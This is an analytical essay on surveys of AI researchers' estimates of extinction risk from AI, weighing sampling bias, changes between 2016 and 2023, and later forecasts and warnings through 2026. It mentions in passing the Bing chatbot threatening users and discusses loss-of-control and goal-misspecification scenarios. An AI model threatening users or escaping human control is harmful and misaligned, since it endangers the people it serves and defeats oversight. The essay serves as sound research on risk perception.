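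Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* criticized the 2022 survey for having a small sample and covering only two machine learning conferences. The 2023 survey largely addressed both objections, with almost four times as many respondents and four more venues, and the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

All six venues are general ones for machine learning or AI research, so the results represent the people who publish there, not everyone who studies AI. The same limit applied in 2016 and 2022, so it can't explain a trend.

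### Recognition, funding and interest in the subject

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* warned that the 2023 survey may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective. This could happen if people recognized the organizers. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, which works to prevent catastrophes from AI, and researchers who share its concerns may be more willing to take part. The 2023 invitation was vague about the subject, but it named some of the authors and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys. Grace argues in the FAQ that the linked pages do not feature extinction prominently. That is true of the 2016 abstract, which is about timing, but less so of the page on the 2022 survey, where the 5% is listed second in the summary of results.

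Grace also tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations got similar response rates. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. Response rates could also be similar if a logo attracted worried people and put off about as many sceptics. Comparing the risk answers of people who saw different logos would be a better test.

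More researchers probably recognized the survey in 2023 than in 2022, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, because the earlier results had received so much publicity. If recognition mainly attracts worried people, it should have raised the 2023 estimates. It could then be hiding part of a fall in concern, but not a rise.

Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias for the funders' sake. Outsiders have to take her word about the incentives. The team's practices are more reassuring, because the team kept the wording of the main risk question, registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance and released the anonymized answers.

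Grace's strongest reply draws on a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". She treats this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community.

She then looked only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Such people are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of strong feelings about its subject. It is therefore very unlikely that the 5% median came from people who took the survey because they were worried about AI, though they could still have raised the mean.

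People who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the same questions. Another table in the 2025 paper seems to show a much wider gap, with 71% of this group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. The 71% can't be right if the group's median for that outcome was 5%, as the paper also reports. The table needs to be checked against the data before anyone relies on it.

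### How respondents differed from non-respondents

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. The table gives each group's share of respondents, or its response rate, relative to the comparison rate the authors used.

| Group | Relative rate |
|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
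| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| People in Asia | 84% |

These gaps are large, but they affect the results only if the groups hold different opinions. Researchers in industry and academia had similar opinions on extremely bad outcomes, as did researchers with more and fewer citations. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the samples. Correcting for their underrepresentation would raise that share by about three percentage points. Even if every woman had put the worst outcome at 0%, this correction would lower the mean of 9% by only about 0.3 percentage points. Including more people from Asia would, if anything, raise the risk estimates.

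The 2016 respondents differed from non-respondents in some of the same ways. They had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and 5% of them were women, compared with 10% of non-respondents. Grace and colleagues did not find a significant difference by region. Since less established researchers and men were overrepresented in both years, most of the resulting bias should cancel out when comparing 2016 with 2023.

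But public profiles don't reveal what people think about AI. If two researchers have the same job, country and number of citations, one may answer and the other may not because their opinions differ. In their 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out bias from characteristics they hadn't measured.

### How many missing sceptics would it take?

We can use the 2023 figures to estimate how much bias of this kind it would take to bring the share of respondents giving at least 5% below half, and so the median below 5%. The next table starts from the published share and makes three pessimistic assumptions, one at a time.

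| Assumption about the 2023 survey | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| No correction | 58% |
| Everyone with a "particular interest" in the subject gave at least 5%, and the team removes them all | 53% |
| One in ten non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, and all of them would have given less than 5% | 53% |
| All 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing would have given less than 5% | 49% |

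Only the last assumption brings the median below 5%, and it is very unlikely to be true. If just 7% of the people who looked at the survey and left would have given at least 5%, the median would not change. They could see at most three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned extinction.

The figure of one in ten comes from what Grace calls "a tiny informal poll". In 2024 she invited people who didn't want to take the survey to explain why. Of the twelve who did, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. If one in six of all non-respondents had stayed away for such reasons and would have given less than 5%, the share would be just under 50%. Twelve people are far too few to establish the true figure, but the calculation shows that correcting for a moderate boycott by sceptics could lower the median.

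The higher figures are more sensitive to who answered. On the loss-of-control question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so if worried researchers were even slightly overrepresented, correcting for that would bring the median below 10%. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If the extra money brought in people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, and their answers matched everyone else's, there would be much less doubt about whether non-response skewed the results.

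## Did events between the surveys change researchers' minds?

The events that made AI risk front-page news, including the release of ChatGPT and a public warning about extinction, happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' forecast dates also changed in that period. But their attitudes to AI safety hardly changed after ChatGPT, and the largest recorded change in those attitudes was between 2016 and 2022.

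### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 2016 survey |
| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors |
| April and May 2022 | Google presents the language model PaLM, OpenAI the image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind the multi-purpose system Gato |
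| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 2022 survey |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot, which threatens some users and declares its love to a journalist |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 30 May 2023 | Leading AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war |
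| 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2023 survey |
| 30 October 2023 | The White House issues an executive order on AI |
| 1 and 2 November 2023 | The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit |

AlphaGo's victory came before the first survey, so it can't explain a change between the first and second. The 2016 questionnaire mentioned AlphaGo in describing one task, which was to beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they had played. It noted that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games and Lee Sedol 50,000.

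Grace and colleagues list the White House order and the summit among the developments of an "eventful year", but both came after their survey closed, so respondents could have known only that governments were preparing to act.

The 2023 survey went to researchers who had published papers in 2022. ChatGPT had almost no effect on who was eligible, because OpenAI released it during that year's NeurIPS conference, months after the organizers had accepted the papers. Its release could still have affected what these researchers thought and whether they answered.

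### Attitudes to safety changed before ChatGPT

All three surveys asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research relative to now. They also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, that a very capable system may pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about, and push that thing to an extreme. For example, a system told only to maximize a factory's output has no reason to limit pollution. In the excerpt respondents read, Russell compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

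| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Safety research deserves "more" or "much more" priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Russell's problem is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |

The rise in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022 is about four times its standard error, although only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022. The rise came entirely from people who wanted "much more". AI Impacts reported that their share grew from 14% to 33%, while the share wanting "more" stayed at 35%. The two-point change from 2022 to 2023 is smaller than its standard error.

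*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the increase on 4 August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT came out. By then, the median probability respondents gave to "extremely good" outcomes had also fallen, from 20% to 10%.

Opinions about Russell's problem also changed mainly between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI rose from 8% to 27% over that period. Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 answers as following the same pattern as those from 2022. One exception is the share calling it "among the most important problems in the field", which rose from 5% in 2016 to 21% in 2022, then fell to 13% in 2023. A rise from 37% to 41% in the share choosing "very important" offset half of that fall.

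Researchers can want more safety research without believing that extinction is likely. The survey defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and its examples included work on making systems easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. After seeing unreliable language models, a researcher could have come to value such work much more while still giving an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance.

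### News about capability rather than danger

One explanation for the difference in timing is that researchers learned from the events of 2022 and 2023 that AI was advancing faster than they had thought, but learned little about whether it would be dangerous. Researchers can change one belief without changing the other. The blog Slate Star Codex, discussing the 2016 survey, noted that earlier research had found only a modest correlation between short timelines and high estimates of risk.

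If this explanation is right, researchers should have changed their forecast dates most for the skills that the new systems displayed, while their opinions about what follows HLMI should have stayed the same.

The first prediction does fairly well. Seven task forecasts moved significantly earlier between 2022 and 2023, and five of the seven involve speech or writing:

- transcribing noisy speech
- translating speech after learning from subtitled films
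- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- writing a bestseller.

About 12 of the 32 tasks involve language. Estimates moved for five of these and for two of the other 20. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. Field also cites an earlier survey in which ChatGPT's release significantly affected how participants saw progress toward human-level AI.

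The results fit the second prediction even better. Grace and colleagues asked how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 20% and 80% in all three surveys. The median rating of an argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, was "about even chance" every time. Respondents in 2023 also considered Russell's problem just as hard as those in 2022 had.

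Respondents were also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 55% in 2023. This difference could be due to chance, even if everyone in the 2022 survey had answered the question.

This result is surprising given what researchers thought the misunderstandings were. In 2016, 74 respondents described the most important ones. When AI Impacts sorted their answers, the most common complaint, from 13 people, was that worried people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. By 2023 researchers themselves expected human-level AI much sooner, so this complaint should have become somewhat weaker. Perhaps they had other misunderstandings in mind by then, or they thought the public was again expecting too much of the technology too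 soon.

The explanation has two difficulties. First, GPT-3 and the models of early 2022 were also striking advances in capability, yet the HLMI date was only one year earlier in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey. Such a small change means that progress had roughly matched expectations, so for the explanation to hold, researchers must have found the later systems more surprising. Second, GPT-4 could plausibly have surprised specialists, but ChatGPT is less likely to have done so, because OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training in early 2022. Some researchers may have responded more to using a chatbot, or to the public excitement, than to any technical result.

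The other difficulty is that several of the events were explicitly about danger. The Bing chatbot misbehaved in public, and two of the field's most cited scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the extinction statement. To explain why the risk estimates didn't rise, one has to assume that most researchers learned little from either event. That may be true of Bing, since researchers already knew that language models produce strange text, but it is harder to believe of Hinton and Bengio's signatures.

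### Good and bad news

Researchers may instead have learned a lot about AI's dangers, some of it reassuring. ChatGPT usually did what people asked, which could be evidence that controlling AI is easier than Russell feared. Governments and companies had also started to respond. In July 2023 the head of the AI company Anthropic testified at a Senate hearing on regulating AI, and OpenAI published its plans for advancing AI governance. In September California's governor signed an executive order on AI.

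Good and bad news could have left the median at 5% without balancing exactly, because so many people answer in round numbers that a small net change might not move it. But if they had offset each other, researchers' views of the individual factors behind the risk should have moved in opposite directions. For example, if chatbots made the technical problem look easier, fewer people should have called it hard. If governments and companies seemed to be handling the risk, fewer should have wanted more safety research, but neither share fell.

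Answers to the extinction questions were no more spread out in 2023 than in 2022. In both years, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points for the any-cause version and 29 for the loss-of-control version. If the same news had reassured some researchers and alarmed others, that range should have widened.

On the five-outcome question, the mean probabilities of both the best and worst outcomes fell. A mix of good and bad news would more naturally have raised both, by making AI seem more capable of benefit and harm. The good and bad news could still have cancelled out within individual researchers' overall judgments, which these questions would not reveal, but nothing in the results suggests this happened.

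### Warnings from before 2022

The timing fits better if researchers had already absorbed the main arguments about AI risk by the summer of 2022. If so, they would have learned little from a public letter, and their concern should have risen before 2022 and levelled off afterwards.

Support for safety research and the ratings of Russell's problem follow this path closely. The risk estimates also follow it between 2016 and 2022, when both the mean for an extremely bad outcome and the share giving it at least a 50% chance rose. The means for the extinction questions were nearly the same in 2022 and 2023, as the explanation predicts. It does not predict the fall on the five-outcome question in 2023, but it is doubtful that this fall reflects a general loss of concern, because the extinction answers held steady.

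The best-known early warnings can't be the whole cause of the rise, because they came before the first survey. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Russell's essay and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity all appeared in 2014. Their arguments may have taken years to spread through the field, or systems like GPT-3 may have made them seem less hypothetical.

Most researchers have heard of AI safety, but few have studied it closely. In the interviews summarized in *analyze transcripts*, 76% of the AI researchers had heard of AI safety, though only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Grace and colleagues report that 8% of survey respondents in 2016 had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and in 2023 the figure was 7.6%. Between 2016 and 2022, a general sense that safety is a respectable concern probably spread more than detailed knowledge of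 the arguments did.

The interviews also suggest that researchers had not heard everything that could change their minds. Five to six months later, 51% of participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These are self-reports, and the effect could have been less concern as well as more. But if an interview could affect half of the participants, the events of 2023 could presumably have affected many researchers too. "Already absorbed" is therefore too strong, although an earlier shift in the field's opinion fits the data better than any of the other explanations.

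### Repeating a published figure

Respondents may also have given 5% because they had read that AI researchers say 5%. The figure had been public since AI Impacts reported the 2016 results, and the 2022 survey had received wide press coverage.

Copying can't explain the 5% in 2016, since respondents then had no earlier result to copy. It also explains the 2022 answers poorly, because the share of respondents giving a probability of 50% or more tripled, whereas copying should have made answers cluster around the published median.

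The 2023 answers to the five-outcome question look more like copying, because there were fewer high estimates. About 20% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. In 2022 that share could have been anywhere from 2% to 27%, based on the published results, so it is unclear whether it grew. Anyone with the anonymized data could count the answers of exactly 5% in each year.

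Two other facts count against the idea. If more people had been repeating a number, the spread of answers to the extinction questions should have shrunk, but it did not. And the claim that circulated most in 2023 was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. Respondents who remembered it would have been drawn toward 10%, yet the share who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell. Some people may have repeated a figure, but too few to explain the steady median.

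A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results thought it was unclear which way coverage of earlier results would bias the survey. AI Impacts could get a rough answer by asking respondents whether they had seen previous results and comparing those who had with those who hadn't.

### Why the surveys can't isolate the effect of an event

The 2022 survey put the old questions to "a mostly-new set of humans", according to a team member's comment on the forum version of Grace's (2022) announcement. The surveys therefore measure the net change in the group's answers, which can be small even if many researchers changed their minds.

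Even if the same people had answered the five-outcome question in 2022 and 2023, the published figures would not show how many of them changed their minds. The share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. This could mean that one person in ten dropped below that line and nobody else crossed it. It could also mean that everyone in the original 48% dropped below the line and a different 38% of the sample rose above it, in which case 86% of researchers crossed it. Similarly, the median could stay the same because nobody reconsidered or because alarmed and reassured researchers swapped views.

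Only a panel survey can distinguish these cases. Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, but that was before GPT-3 and ChatGPT were released.

A panel would still not show which event mattered, because three surveys give only two intervals, and the second contains ChatGPT, the Bing episode, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier over that interval. ChatGPT or GPT-4 could account for the whole change, or each could account for part of it while the public warnings moved the date in either direction. The timing of changes within an interval is also unknown. Support for safety research could have risen soon after the 2016 survey or in the spring of 2022, and forecasts could have started to shorten in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

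If AI Impacts surveyed a small random group of researchers every week, a jump in the answers just after a major release would be good evidence that the release caused it, provided no other big news came out that week. The existing data don't allow even a crude version of this comparison, because none of the events in the table happened while the 2022 or 2023 survey was open.

Another option is to survey the same people shortly before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this at a Harvard discussion of AI risk, asking the audience how large the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority the risk deserved. The short gap leaves little time for other news to affect the answers. However, people who choose to attend such an event differ from AI researchers in general, and the views they report straight afterwards may not last.

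An experiment would test the effect of warnings more directly. AI Impacts could show a random half of respondents the extinction statement and its signatories before asking the risk questions. Any difference between the two halves' answers would measure the immediate effect of reading the statement. That effect would likely be smaller than it would have been in 2023, because most researchers have probably heard of the statement by now.

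## What do other and later surveys of AI researchers find?

The survey most similar to those by AI Impacts was conducted in 2019 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. Its median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys. Most other surveys cover different questions, such as what worries researchers most or whether they want AI development to slow down. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but appears not to have published the results by early December 2026, so its newest available answers are from October 2023.

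### A median of 2% in 2019

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018. Two of the team, Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had worked on the 2016 survey. They reused many of its questions but changed the definition of human-level AI.

| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 524 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% |
| What machines must be able to do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them |
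| Year by which this has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 |
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 2% |

The 2019 standard is easier to meet, because it allows machines to fail at some tasks and to cost more than people. Other things being equal, the forecast date should have been earlier than in 2016, but it was about the same. Researchers in 2019 may therefore have been slightly less impressed by progress in AI than those in 2016.

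A second result is consistent with the first. Zhang and colleagues contacted people who had answered in 2016 again and asked them about the original, stricter milestone. The year by which the group gave it a 50% chance of being reached moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising in such a small panel.

Because the median was 2%, at most half of the 2019 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Even if only 300 of the 524 people in the 2019 survey answered this question, the gap of at least eight percentage points would be more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

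It is much less clear that the answers changed between 2016 and 2019. Because answers cluster at round numbers, a fall from 52% to 48% in the share giving at least 5% could have lowered the median from 5% to 2%. A change that small could be sampling error.

The new definition may also have lowered the estimates. Machines that can do 90% of paid tasks sound less capable of ending human control than machines that can do everything. But this effect shouldn't be very large if respondents were thinking about the long run, because machines that met the lower standard would probably help people build better ones. The best way to separate the effect of the new wording from a change in opinion would be to compare the panel members' answers about extremely bad outcomes with their own answers from 2016.

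The 2019 result shows that machine learning researchers have not always given 5% when asked about extremely bad outcomes. It is weak evidence that concern fell after 2016, because the definition changed and the medians exaggerate small differences. If concern did fall, the increase that AI Impacts found by 2022 must have been steeper than its surveys suggest, and must have happened between 2019 and 2022, the period in which OpenAI presented GPT-3.

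### When researchers call a catastrophe "plausible"

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among respondents who had published repeatedly at the field's main venues in recent years, 36% agreed, a figure that is widely quoted.

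Improve the News' *Survey*, a news digest, ran the result under a headline about researchers who "fear" such a catastrophe, but they had agreed only that it was plausible. Someone could call it plausible without being afraid, whether they put the chance at 1% or 30%, so the 36% figure can't be converted into a median probability.

The question also covers different disasters from those in the AI Impacts surveys. It leaves out cases such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus, because the harm has to come from decisions made by the AI system. But it includes disasters that most of humanity would survive.

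AI Impacts began its 2022 survey the same summer. In that survey, 75% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero, and 48% gave it at least 10%. If the two groups had similar opinions, many people must have given a catastrophe some probability but been unwilling to call it plausible. Language researchers may also have been less worried than machine learning researchers as a whole. Either way, the survey supports the more modest conclusion that more than a handful of people were seriously concerned before ChatGPT came out.

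### What worries researchers most

The largest of these surveys appears to contradict the AI Impacts results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. The team, at University College London (UCL), surveyed researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses.

Its sample was broader than AI Impacts'. The team collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI categories of a preprint server since January 2020. The list included people who build AI, scientists who use it as a tool, and social scientists who study its effects. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

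Respondents chose from lists of benefits and harms, and then answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. The next table shows the four most common categories and three others that relate to the AI Impacts questions.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
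| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it. They present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give to extinction.

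But the 3% is compatible with a median of 5% on the AI Impacts questions, because the open question measures what is foremost in people's minds, while AI Impacts asks how likely they think a particular outcome is. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction could easily write "fake news" when asked for a single worry, since it is already happening.

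The figures also depend on how the team sorted the answers. Someone who wrote about losing control of AI could be counted under "alignment and control" even if they had in mind the same disaster as AI Impacts' loss-of-control question. The existential risk and control categories together account for about 7%, if no answer was counted in both. Some people who wrote about powerful companies or malicious use may also have been thinking of very severe outcomes, though the examples the team quotes are mostly about more ordinary harms.

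The survey does show that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, which is evidence against reading a 5% median as a sign of widespread dread in the field. This fits with AI Impacts' finding that only about a tenth of its 2023 respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Both surveys also found that researchers are mostly optimistic. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Many AI Impacts respondents would fit in that group, since they expected a good outcome but still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance.

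### A dispute about method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' approach as well as its emphasis, arguing that asking for probabilities treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the answers reveal little about uncertainty or disagreement within the field. The second criticism is fair for many news reports, which give only the median, but less so for the data, since answers ranging from 0% to above 50% clearly show disagreement.

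The two teams agree more about the purpose of such surveys than their argument suggests. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's summary, says that the researchers' answers are valuable for showing how they currently perceive risk, not for predicting the future. Grace likewise defends the AI Impacts surveys mainly as evidence of what researchers think.

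AI Impacts criticized the UCL survey in turn, giving its response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures come from the same 99,516 invitations:

- 7,595 people started the survey (7.6%)
- 5,318 completed it (5.3%)
- 4,260 responses went into the analysis (4.3%).

AI Impacts' 15% response rate for 2023 counts everyone who answered at least one question, so comparing it with the UCL team's 4% overstates the difference. Counting only completed surveys is fairer, and gives 5% of the people the UCL team invited and about 14% of those AI Impacts reached.

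The UCL survey is still more open to non-response bias. The team offered no payment and sent two reminders, and AI Impacts notes that the team doesn't appear to have measured how respondents differed from non-respondents. The direction of any bias is unclear. A survey from a department of science and technology studies may have attracted researchers who are interested in AI's effects on society and more likely to name misinformation or inequality than extinction.

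### The unpublished 2024 survey

AI Impacts could settle some of these questions with data from its fourth survey, which it ran in 2024, the same year as the UCL survey. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer evidence on the 5% figure in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". When AI Impacts published its FAQ on 31 October 2025, the results were still "coming soon".

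No results seem to have appeared in the following thirteen months, and there is no sign of a newer round. This is a long delay for the series. AI Impacts published its 2022 results the day after the survey closed, and released the results of its October 2023 survey as a preprint in January 2024.

Other researchers therefore still use the 2023 answers as a benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the 1,321 answers to the any-cause extinction question with those of 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in the title is twice the researchers' median of 5%, but it isn't a new expert estimate, because developers train such models on text that probably includes reports of these surveys.

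The 2024 results would show whether the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance kept falling after 2023, or whether the fall appeared in only one survey. They would not show what researchers think now. AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and nobody appears to have published answers to the AI Impacts questions collected since then.

### Interviews and expert forecasts since 2025

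The more recent evidence comes from smaller or differently chosen groups. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The interviewees agreed that AI might eventually improve itself but disagreed about when, and about what governments should do. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. In 2023, AI Impacts found the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes in industry and academia, but its industry group extended well beyond the few leading companies. The split that Field and colleagues found could therefore exist without appearing in the AI Impacts results.

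In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked a panel of experts how likely it was that a catastrophe involving AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. Assuming slow progress in AI, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave 1% by 2030, about twelve times as high, though the institute describes the overall increase as roughly fivefold.

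This is close to the comparison the AI Impacts surveys lack, because the panel considered the same danger at different speeds of progress. The experts evidently expect faster progress to bring more risk by a given date. Part of the increase is automatic, since the most dangerous systems may not exist by 2030 if progress is slow. The increase therefore doesn't show that the experts think such systems are more dangerous when they arrive early, although one that persisted to 2100 would be harder to explain any other way.

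The panel's 2% by 2100 is for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which far more disasters would do than kill everyone, yet it is lower than the 5% median on AI Impacts' 100-year question. But the 2% assumes slow progress, and AI Impacts' question also counts permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. The institute also didn't select its experts for having published machine learning papers. So the lower figure is not evidence that researchers have become less worried since 2023.

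The institute's 2026 timing forecasts can't extend the AI Impacts series either, because they are about software tasks, and a machine could do a day's programming and still be far from doing every human task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028. The order was the opposite in the institute's 2022 tournament, where experts gave artificial general intelligence a higher chance of arriving this century than superforecasters did.

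Estimates also depend heavily on whom the organizers invite. For example, in February 2026, 59 AI safety leaders at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

### The warnings of September 2026

The risk of extinction from AI became front-page news again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him.

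Others joined in over the following days. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These people chose to speak, and most of them specialize in the subject, so their views can't show how opinion in the wider field has changed.

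A survey reported two months later might provide more evidence on that. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. If they answered after Coxon's resignation, the publicity could have affected their opinions and their willingness to take part.

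The difference between this majority and the 35% of AI Impacts respondents who preferred slower progress in 2023 does not show that support for slowing down has grown by half, because the AI Impacts question was about AI progress in general, not frontier systems. A researcher could be happy with rapid progress in medical AI and still want companies to stop building ever more powerful general systems. The two results would measure a trend only if both surveys had used the same question and similar samples.

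Support for slowing AI development also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher may support a pause because of a 5% risk of extinction, or because of unemployment, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies. Even if a large majority wanted to slow development, the median estimate of extinction risk could be 5% or several times higher.
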